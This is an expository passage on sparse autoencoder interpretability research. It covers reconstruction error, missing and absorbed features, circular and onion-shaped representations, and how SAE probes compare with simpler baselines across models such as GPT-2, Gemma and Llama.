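Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their largest SAE. This avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activations to zero. They consider this figure misleading because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

They prefer to measure how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss corresponded to 10% of the compute used for its original training. Both numbers describe the same substitution, but the SAE seems almost functionally complete by the first measure, whereas by the second, replacing activations at a single layer appears to have undone the benefit of most of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

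Compute figures can exaggerate the effect of the missing variance, since large increases in compute often reduce loss only modestly. But the comparison still shows that the missing variance matters for predicting text.

Engels and colleagues tested which part of the error raised the loss. They ran Gemma 2 9B on the reconstruction plus the linear error, and then on the reconstruction plus the nonlinear error. Adding either part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have helped slightly more. This suggests that the nonlinear error is not just noise that later layers ignore, since restoring such noise would not have improved the predictions.

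People usually rely on descriptions of a dictionary's latents, and these descriptions lose further information. Gao and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 Small by describing each latent as a set of short token patterns, with wildcards where any token would do. They used the patterns to predict the latent values, decoded the predictions into activations and ran the rest of the model on them. The patterns explained more of the model's performance than a description based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens. That is a weak baseline, although token patterns are too simple to express most abstract concepts.

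### The dispute over harmful errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors were "pathological". He replaced an activation either with its SAE reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities much more, as measured by KL divergence. If that comparison is fair, SAEs tend to lose information that is unusually important to the model's predictions.

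Critics objected to the random points because Gurnee chose the displacements without favoring any direction, although real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Much of each displacement was therefore along directions in which real activations hardly vary, where the model may be less sensitive.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with two more baselines, one using random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations and the other using real activations. They confirmed Gurnee's result for his original baseline, but the new baselines generally had effects closer to those of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, the SAE reconstructions had nearly the same effect as the matched random vectors.

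Engels and colleagues summarise this study and a related one by saying that the effect disappears with a better baseline. Lee and Heimersheim more cautiously say that changing the baseline mitigates the effect, and they note considerable differences between layers that they can't yet explain.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, compared reconstructions with real activations by moving an activation towards a target in small steps and recording the step at which the model's output changed fastest. The average was step 41.1 for real activations as targets, 41.5 for SAE reconstructions and 52.5 for random targets. With step size measured differently, the averages were 51.6, 53.3 and 65.0. The model responded to reconstructions much as it did to real activations, and the researchers interpret the slight delay as a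 small loss of information.

These results make it unlikely that SAE errors are generally much more harmful than other realistic changes of the same size, at least in GPT-2. But the errors can still be harmful. A realistic change of that size can do considerable damage, and the increase in GPT-4's loss doesn't depend on which random baseline is fair.

### London boroughs

Reconstruction error measures how much of the activations an SAE misses, but not which concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for particular concepts in three SAEs trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. These had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

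For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short text such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responded to. A latent described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count, while one described as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not.

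Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and could name tens of streets in many areas. In the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They conclude that the model has many more features than the dictionary contains.

The list of boroughs is useful because it doesn't come from the dictionary. The model can name them all in its own answers, so ignorance can't explain the missing 40%. However, the search could have missed a borough's latent because it was only the sixth most active or because Claude described it too vaguely. The model might also represent some boroughs more clearly at another layer, or only when a question requires the information.

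### How common a concept must be to get a latent

To find out why some concepts had latents and others didn't, Templeton and colleagues examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100–200 concepts in each group. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and counted how often the names appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts were imperfect because a search for the element lead also finds the verb.

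Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was slightly below

$$f \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

where $N_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of latents that are ever active. By this rule, the smallest dictionary should include about half of the concepts that appear once per million tokens. In the 34-million-latent SAE, about 65% of latents were dead, leaving about 12 million alive, so its threshold was around one appearance per 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided.

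A concept that appears once in a billion tokens has $f = 10^{-9}$, so a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of including it. That is more than 80 times as many as the largest of these dictionaries had. If 65% of latents were dead again, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each latent, the training data would also have to grow in proportion to the number of latents.

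A concept this rare may still be important, and the model may still have learned it, since it would appear 1,000 times in a trillion tokens of training text. The rule implies that a dictionary trained on ordinary text may well lack latents for the unusual situations that safety researchers most want to detect.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that Zipf's law may explain the rule. In many texts, the frequency of the $n$th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/n$. If concepts follow the same pattern and a dictionary includes the most common ones first, the rarest concept in a dictionary of $N$ latents has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. The bias towards common features in experiments with planted features fits this explanation. But the SAEs' training data resembled the model's, so it isn't clear whether a concept has to be common in the SAEs' data, the model's or both.

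A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two latents could specify together if one meant "large non-capital city" and the other "in New York state". Some of the missing boroughs may be represented this way. The 60% figure is therefore evidence that the SAE lacks latents for some concepts, but it doesn't measure how much information about boroughs the SAE loses. Researchers could measure that loss by testing whether a probe identifies the borough as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation.

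### Stitching dictionaries together

Researchers can compare two dictionaries without a list of concepts. In Templeton and colleagues' results, the San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the 4-million-latent dictionary and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had earthquake latents unlike any nearby latent in the smallest. Larger dictionaries therefore seem to both split existing latents and add new ones. Leask and colleagues developed a method for distinguishing these cases.

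Their method, SAE stitching, uses the fact that an SAE's output is a sum of contributions from individual latents. A researcher can add the contribution of one latent from a large SAE to the output of a small SAE and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the small SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small SAE probably represented the same information already, and they call it a reconstruction latent. For example, if both SAEs have a latent for French text with a value of 2, adding the large SAE's latent gives a total of 4, twice the correct amount.

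The full procedure for turning a small dictionary into a larger one has four steps:

1. For each latent in the large SAE, find the latent in the small SAE with the most similar decoder direction.
2. Classify the large SAE's latent as novel if the cosine similarity is below a threshold, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2.
3. Add the novel latents to the small SAE one at a time.
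4. Group the remaining latents of both SAEs by similarity, and replace each group from the small SAE with the matching group from the large one.

The similarity threshold is a shortcut, because testing every combination of latents would take too long. It misclassifies some latents, but in GPT-2, latents below the threshold tended to improve the reconstruction when Leask and colleagues added them one at a time.

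They applied the procedure to GPT-2 dictionaries, doubling the size four times, from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding novel latents improved reconstruction on average at every step and raised L0, the number of active latents. Swapping the matching groups also improved reconstruction on average, but it lowered L0 because the larger dictionary could represent similar information with fewer active latents.

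The dictionary with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in the one with 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The mean squared error of both SAEs was higher on inputs where this latent was active:

| SAE | Latent inactive | Latent active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
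| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

The smaller SAE's error increased twice as much, and Leask and colleagues saw a similar pattern on average across all 657 latents. This is good evidence that the smaller SAE leaves out particular information rather than just describing everything less precisely.

Stitching can show that a dictionary is incomplete, but not that it is complete. The largest dictionary in a comparison can't be checked against a larger one, and comparing two dictionaries won't reveal a feature that both lack, perhaps because it is too rare or isn't a direction.

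### Latents that divide into other latents

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, so the larger dictionary might have combined simpler latents, as in the earlier "blue square" example. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them.

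The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, divided into parts for science and scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby included parts for sports, words starting with R, and Ireland. To check the descriptions, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

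The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the unexplained part may include something specific to Einstein. Still, the result supports Templeton and colleagues' point about New York City, since a smaller dictionary could convey much of the same information with several general latents.

### When a latent exists but stays silent

A dictionary may have a latent for a concept that is inactive on some inputs where the concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using the first letters of words, because the answers are easy to check. They showed Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked about a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token, and compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to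 the probe's.

Some letters had two latents. In one dictionary, for example, one responded to tokens starting with a lowercase l and the other to tokens starting with a capital L. This is feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. Chanin and colleagues don't consider it much of a problem, because researchers can find both latents and combine them. They detected splitting by training a probe on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding another latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted the group as a split.

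Another dictionary had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short", even though the model could spell "short" and the linear probe classified it correctly. Instead, a latent for "short" and variants such as "SHORT" was active. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent was on other words, so it added about the same amount of the "starts with S" direction.

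When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" latent, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. They then removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. On the word "short", this latent represented the first letter in place of the general "starts with S" latent, which they call feature absorption.

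### Why absorption saves latents

Absorption occurs when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in a small experiment with four planted features, represented by perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. One feature, the parent, was present in 25% of inputs. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When a second feature, present in 5% of inputs, could occur only with the parent, the SAE learned an absorbing latent.

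The sparsity penalty explains the result. Let $d_0$ be the parent's direction and $d_1$ the child's. With a separate latent for each, an input containing both features needs two active latents with a value of 1 each, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with the direction $(d_0 + d_1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the same reconstruction with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. On average over all inputs:

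| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27 |
| Active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Training an SAE for sparsity therefore favors the version with absorption. The reconstruction is just as accurate, so neither explained variance nor the model's loss would reveal the problem. Anyone who reads both latents can still tell when the parent feature is present, but a researcher who monitors only the parent's latent would miss a fifth of the parent's occurrences. With first letters, there could be many absorbing latents, each for a different word, and the researcher would have to know about all of them.

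To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a case as absorption if another latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling task and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the share of positive examples correctly classified by the probe that meet these criteria. They consider the rate a conservative estimate because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent is only weakly active. The method works only up to layer 17, because in later layers the model has already moved the spelling information to another token.

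Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Llama and Qwen models. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the linear probes' F1 scores. As on SynthSAEBench, latents in SAEs with a higher L0 missed fewer words but produced more false positives.

Larger and sparser dictionaries had higher absorption rates. This makes the frequency rule less encouraging, because enlarging a dictionary to give rare concepts their own latents can also create more gaps in the general ones. First letters form an unusually neat hierarchy, so the rates may differ for a concept like deception. But the cause of absorption is general, because more specific concepts nearly always imply broader ones.

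### Dictionaries from 2025

Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Several changes from the first Gemma Scope address known faults. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the new SAEs use Matryoshka training. Its emphasis on general concepts should help against absorption. They also trained some of the SAEs further to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

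Another change was a penalty on latents that are active too often, which eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens. This probably removes many latents that nobody could interpret. But if the model has features present on a quarter of tokens, like the parent feature in the absorption experiment, no single latent can represent them fully.

McDougall and colleagues evaluated the SAEs by unexplained variance, the increase in the model's loss and an automated test of interpretability. Larger dictionaries and higher L0 gave better reconstructions without making the latents much harder to interpret. As in the earlier collection, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction increased the loss more than doing the same for the output of an attention or MLP layer, although the unexplained variance was similar. This is probably because the residual stream carries the results of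 all earlier layers, so an error of the same relative size disturbs more information.

They write that smaller SAEs "completely miss out on some features" that larger ones capture, and they list measuring how much is missing, and how much it matters, as an open problem. They also warn that separate SAEs for each layer can give an incomplete picture when a model spreads one feature over several layers, so the release includes dictionaries trained on several layers at once.

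In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) narrowed the range of text instead of enlarging the dictionary. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models using only medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens in total. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every L0 they compared, and also recovered more of the model's loss.

O'Neill and colleagues repeated the error analysis of Engels and colleagues and found a smaller linear error, so the remaining error was more purely nonlinear. We would expect this if much of the linear error comes from absent features. A term like "infectious mononucleosis" is rare in general text but much more common in medical exam questions, so by the frequency rule it should need a far smaller dictionary to get its own latent.

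They conclude that a medical dictionary of reasonable size can "truly learn all required features" for its field, but their evidence doesn't establish that. The nonlinear error remains, and it contributed to the loss in Engels and colleagues' experiments. The dictionary could also have a small linear error and still miss features that are rare even in medical text, since these add very little to the variance. It is safer to conclude that a dictionary misses less when researchers train it on the kind of text they want to study, though it then reveals little about how the model handles other text.

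## Features that no single direction captures

A larger or more specialised dictionary has more latents, but each still has one direction and one value, as does a linear probe for a single property. Some of what a model represents may not fit this form. Researchers have found representations that form circles across two directions, which linear readouts can recover if they use both. They have also found small networks that store several items along the same directions at different magnitudes, and linear readouts miss these items almost entirely.

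### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points in calendar order around a circle. The circle lies in a plane within activation space. If it has a radius of 1 and Monday is at the right-hand edge, the days have these coordinates:

| Day | $x$ | $y$ |
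|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A readout of $x$ alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday or Thursday from Friday. Adding $y$ separates all three pairs. A single readout at a different angle can give all seven days different values. But even at the best angle, Monday and Tuesday are only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 on the circle, and Sunday falls between Tuesday and Wednesday.

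Calculating with days also requires both coordinates. Wednesday and Saturday have the same $x$, but two days after Wednesday is Friday, with an $x$ of −0.90, and two days after Saturday is Monday, with an $x$ of 1.00. A system that kept only $x$ could not get both answers right.

Seven separate linear probes could still identify the day. A probe for Tuesday can use Tuesday's position as its weights. It then scores 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Tuesday. Seven such probes, or seven such latents, would contain all the information about the day. But a list of them would not include the circle, and the order of the days would appear only in the angles between the seven directions.

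### When two dimensions make one feature

Any two numbers can serve as coordinates in a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a two-dimensional representation is really two separate features. They call a representation reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

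Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each representation came. One score is the lowest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations. The other is the largest share of points within a narrow band around a straight line. The weekday circle is high on the first score and low on the second. Its coordinates depend on each other ($x$ can be 1 only if $y$ is 0), and no line passes through more than two of the seven points.

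The researchers used SAEs to find candidates. An SAE could cover a plane with a few latents that are active together, but the sparsity penalty favours many latents that each cover a small part of it. They therefore grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the plots showed circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. The SAE had preserved the circles, but inspecting its latents one at a time would not have revealed them.

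### Does the model calculate with the circle?

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, even though it has both circles, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

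The researchers fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components of the activations to the day's position on the circle. They then changed that position from one day's to another's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

The circle therefore encodes the starting day, but this doesn't show that the model adds days by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into plain sums, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never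 gave a month.

The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer before layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, the model represents the sum with several other circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, rather than along a single direction. So the weekday circle plays a smaller part in the calculation than it first seemed to, but the calculation still relies on features with more than one dimension.

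### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's representation towards Sunday, while "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that the circle is better described as seven separate points.

In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle of days, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers then moved the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day and asked the model to predict an hour. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large changes in a direction outside the circle's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

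Other inputs didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, the activation mostly moved towards the circle's centre. In web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together, and subtracting this shift left seven distinct clusters.

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays have only seven values, so colours or temperatures may behave differently. If they are right about weekdays, a dictionary with one latent per day omits less than the ring shape suggests, because there are no values between the days.

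### Storing a sequence by size

The circle is compatible with a broad version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a feature may have several directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a stronger exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks represented a token with the same direction wherever it occurred, and indicated the token's position by the magnitude of the vector in that direction. The researchers call these onion representations, because each token has to be peeled off before the next one can be read.

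Suppose that there are only two tokens, with the values +1 and −1, and that each position counts 0.4 times as much as the one before. The state after three tokens is

$$h = t_1 + 0.4\,t_2 + 0.16\,t_3$$

The later tokens can add or subtract at most 0.56, so the sign of $h$ always gives $t_1$. Subtracting $t_1$ leaves a remainder whose sign gives $t_2$, and so on. The trained networks decode similarly. They output a token, receive it back as input and remove it from the state.

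A linear readout can't carry out these steps. The eight possible states are:

| $t_1$, $t_2$ | $h$ if $t_3$ = +1 | $h$ if $t_3$ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.56 | 1.24 |
| +1, −1 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| −1, +1 | −0.44 | −0.76 |
| −1, −1 | −1.24 | −1.56 |

$t_2$ alternates between +1 and −1 from the top row to the bottom, so no single threshold on $h$ can separate its values. The best threshold classifies six of the eight sequences correctly.

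Probes on the trained networks showed the same problem. The table gives their accuracy for state vectors of two sizes. The "onion" probe identifies the strongest token, subtracts it and repeats.

| Probe | 64 numbers | 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| MLP | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Csordás and colleagues also edited the hidden state to swap one token for another. With a hidden size of 64, adding the difference between the two tokens' vectors, scaled for the token's position, worked 87% of the time. Edits that assumed separate linear subspaces worked at most 1% of the time.

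These were small networks trained on one artificial task. The largest ones gave each position its own linear subspace, and even networks of size 64 stored the tokens in a mostly linear form if they didn't receive their own outputs back as input. Nobody has shown that language models use onion representations. Csordás and colleagues suggest that language models might, because these models also have to fit many features into a limited space.

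### How SAEs divide up a shape

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what SAEs do with circles and other curved shapes, which they call manifolds. By their definition, an SAE captures a shape if one small group of latents $S$ can reconstruct every point on it:

$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a point on the shape, $z_i$ and $d_i$ are the value and direction of a latent, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. The number of latents in the group should be close to the number of dimensions the shape occupies. A circle around zero needs at least three latents, because latent values can't be negative.

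Two other possibilities are shattering and dilution. In shattering, each latent covers its own region of the shape, for example with one latent per weekday. In dilution, many latents with overlapping regions are active at once, and no small group of them accounts for the shape.

To test this, the researchers embedded 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each activation was a sum of points from a few shapes plus noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many were active on each input. Small groups of latents captured the shapes best when about four latents were active. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes across unrelated groups, and with many more it diluted them. Raising L0, the number of active latents, can improve reconstruction but make a shape harder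 to find among the latents.

The shapes were recoverable afterwards even when the SAE hadn't captured them. The researchers recorded each latent as active ($s_i = 1$) or inactive ($s_i = -1$) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big)$$

The $b_i$ terms account for how often each latent is active. $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together for reasons that the other latents don't explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents that jointly span a shape have positive couplings, while latents for separate regions have negative ones. Groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign matched the planted shapes, and decoding the groups reproduced all eight types.

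### Shapes in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five architectures on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those with an explained variance above 0.85. On average, reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions, which they classify as dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to years with a particular final digit and others that responded to a particular decade. Together these latents preserved the shape, but none represented the year as a whole.

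Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not reliably identify which ones belonged together. In a small comparison with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings separated the groups much better. Across a whole SAE, the couplings recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, plus one the researchers hadn't been looking for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several concepts blur the couplings.

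### What an encoder can separate

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each SAE architecture can recover only concepts arranged in the way its encoder assumes. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. If two concepts share a direction, one with a size of about 1 and the other about 3, any latent on that direction that is active for the smaller concept will also be active for the larger one.

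In a two-dimensional experiment with clusters at different distances from the centre, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that no line could separate. TopK has more flexible boundaries because its latents compete, but it uses the same number of latents, $k$, for every input. In tests with planted concepts of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only if $k$ exceeded the concept's number of dimensions.

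Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which a latent's value depends on how close the activation is to a stored point. It scored 1 on both clusters. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and the researchers don't claim it is the best choice in general.

The argument is convincing for single latents but weaker for whole dictionaries. In the example with sizes 1 and 3, one latent could have a threshold of 0.5 and another a threshold of 2. The smaller concept would be present when only the latent with the lower threshold is active. The SAE would then contain information about the smaller concept without having a latent for it.

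### Reading several directions together

Researchers can often solve this problem by reading several directions or latents at once. The probe for the weekday circle does this with two outputs. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) extends the idea to shapes that aren't known in advance. It uses labelled examples to fit a linear map from activations to a space of several dimensions, and a second map from each concept value to a point in that space.

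Both methods need labels. Without them, researchers have to search for groups of latents that belong together, and a dictionary with 16,000 latents has about 128 million possible pairs. Statistics such as the Ising couplings narrow the search, but it can still miss groups.

Another reply is that single directions do capture many features. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found single directions for the truth of statements, for latitude and longitude, and for people's years of birth and death. They found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. The exceptions count against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they give little reason to doubt a particular direction that researchers have tested well.

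### The trouble with nonlinear probes

Researchers can train a nonlinear probe, such as a small MLP, to recover features that no linear readout can, because the model's own MLP layers can use such features too. Shi and colleagues say a feature is in nonlinear superposition if some decoder can recover it almost perfectly but no linear decoder can.

A powerful decoder may compute the property itself, as with the GPT-3 probe that Gurnee and colleagues imagined. In the three-token example, a probe that memorised the eight states could read $t_2$ and determine whether $t_1$ and $t_3$ were the same, both without error. The network has to output $t_2$ eventually, but it never needs to compare $t_1$ with $t_3$. The probe's accuracy therefore wouldn't show which property the network represents.

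A less powerful probe can compute less itself, but it may miss information that the network uses. The MLP probe on the small GRUs was 4% accurate, although the networks repeated 97% of sequences correctly. The onion probe worked because Csordás and colleagues had already inspected the gates and formed a hypothesis about how the networks stored the tokens. The probe's success is good evidence for that hypothesis because its steps resemble the network's decoding and because the corresponding edits changed the output as expected. Without such evidence, a high score is hard to interpret, as the nonlinear probes for disc colour in Othello showed.

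## Comparisons with labelled concepts, simpler methods and random baselines

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on properties they have labelled by comparing it with a linear probe. If the probe predicts a property well and no small group of the SAE's latents does, the SAE has failed to isolate a linearly decodable property. Researchers can also use an SAE with random parts as a baseline. If it scores almost as well as a fully trained SAE, a high score is poor evidence that training found the model's features.

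### Where the information can go missing

A researcher can look for a property in one latent, in a few latents, in all of them or in the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. If one latent predicts the property poorly but twenty together predict it well, the dictionary splits the information across latents, as with the chess latents that activate for a knight on F3 only at certain stages of the game. If all the latents together predict it poorly, the encoder has probably lost the information.

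The reconstruction is a stricter test than the full set of latents. A probe with weights $w$ gives

$$w \cdot \hat{h} = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w) \cdot z + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

so every linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the latents. The reverse is false. If two latents have the same decoder direction, for example, the reconstruction contains only the sum of their values, while a probe on the latents can tell them apart.

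### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. To build an SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to those latents. Five baselines used the whole activation: logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small MLP.

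Someone choosing among several methods would normally pick the one that does best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated this choice with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the AUROC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUROC. This can happen because the best method on validation data is sometimes worse than another on test data.

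The researchers had expected SAE probes to help more when the training data were poor, since a short list of meaningful latents leaves less room for fitting accidents. They tried four difficult conditions:

- **Scarce data:** as few as 2 training examples.
- **Imbalance:** positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels were at risk of being wrong, because the researchers flipped them at random.
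- **Distribution shift:** for eight datasets, the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language.

When data were scarce or imbalanced, adding SAE probes to the set of available probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. Under label noise and distribution shift, validation data are a poor guide to test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both conditions.

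A latent can respond to a narrower range of inputs than its description suggests, and so fail under distribution shift. For example, a latent described as responding to "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase.

Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology task. Their SAE probe used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and their baseline did the same with each coordinate of the activation. But single coordinates need not mean anything, so this was a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues replaced it with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

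$$s = \sum_t a_t\, (v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \text{softmax}_t(q \cdot h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and training sets both $q$ and $v$. SAE probes limited to the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the highest value over all tokens raised that share to 19.6%, and adding the learned-attention probe to the baselines cut it to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage came from using all the tokens instead of only the last one.

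*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted some months before. Newer SAE designs may do a little better. Across eight architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

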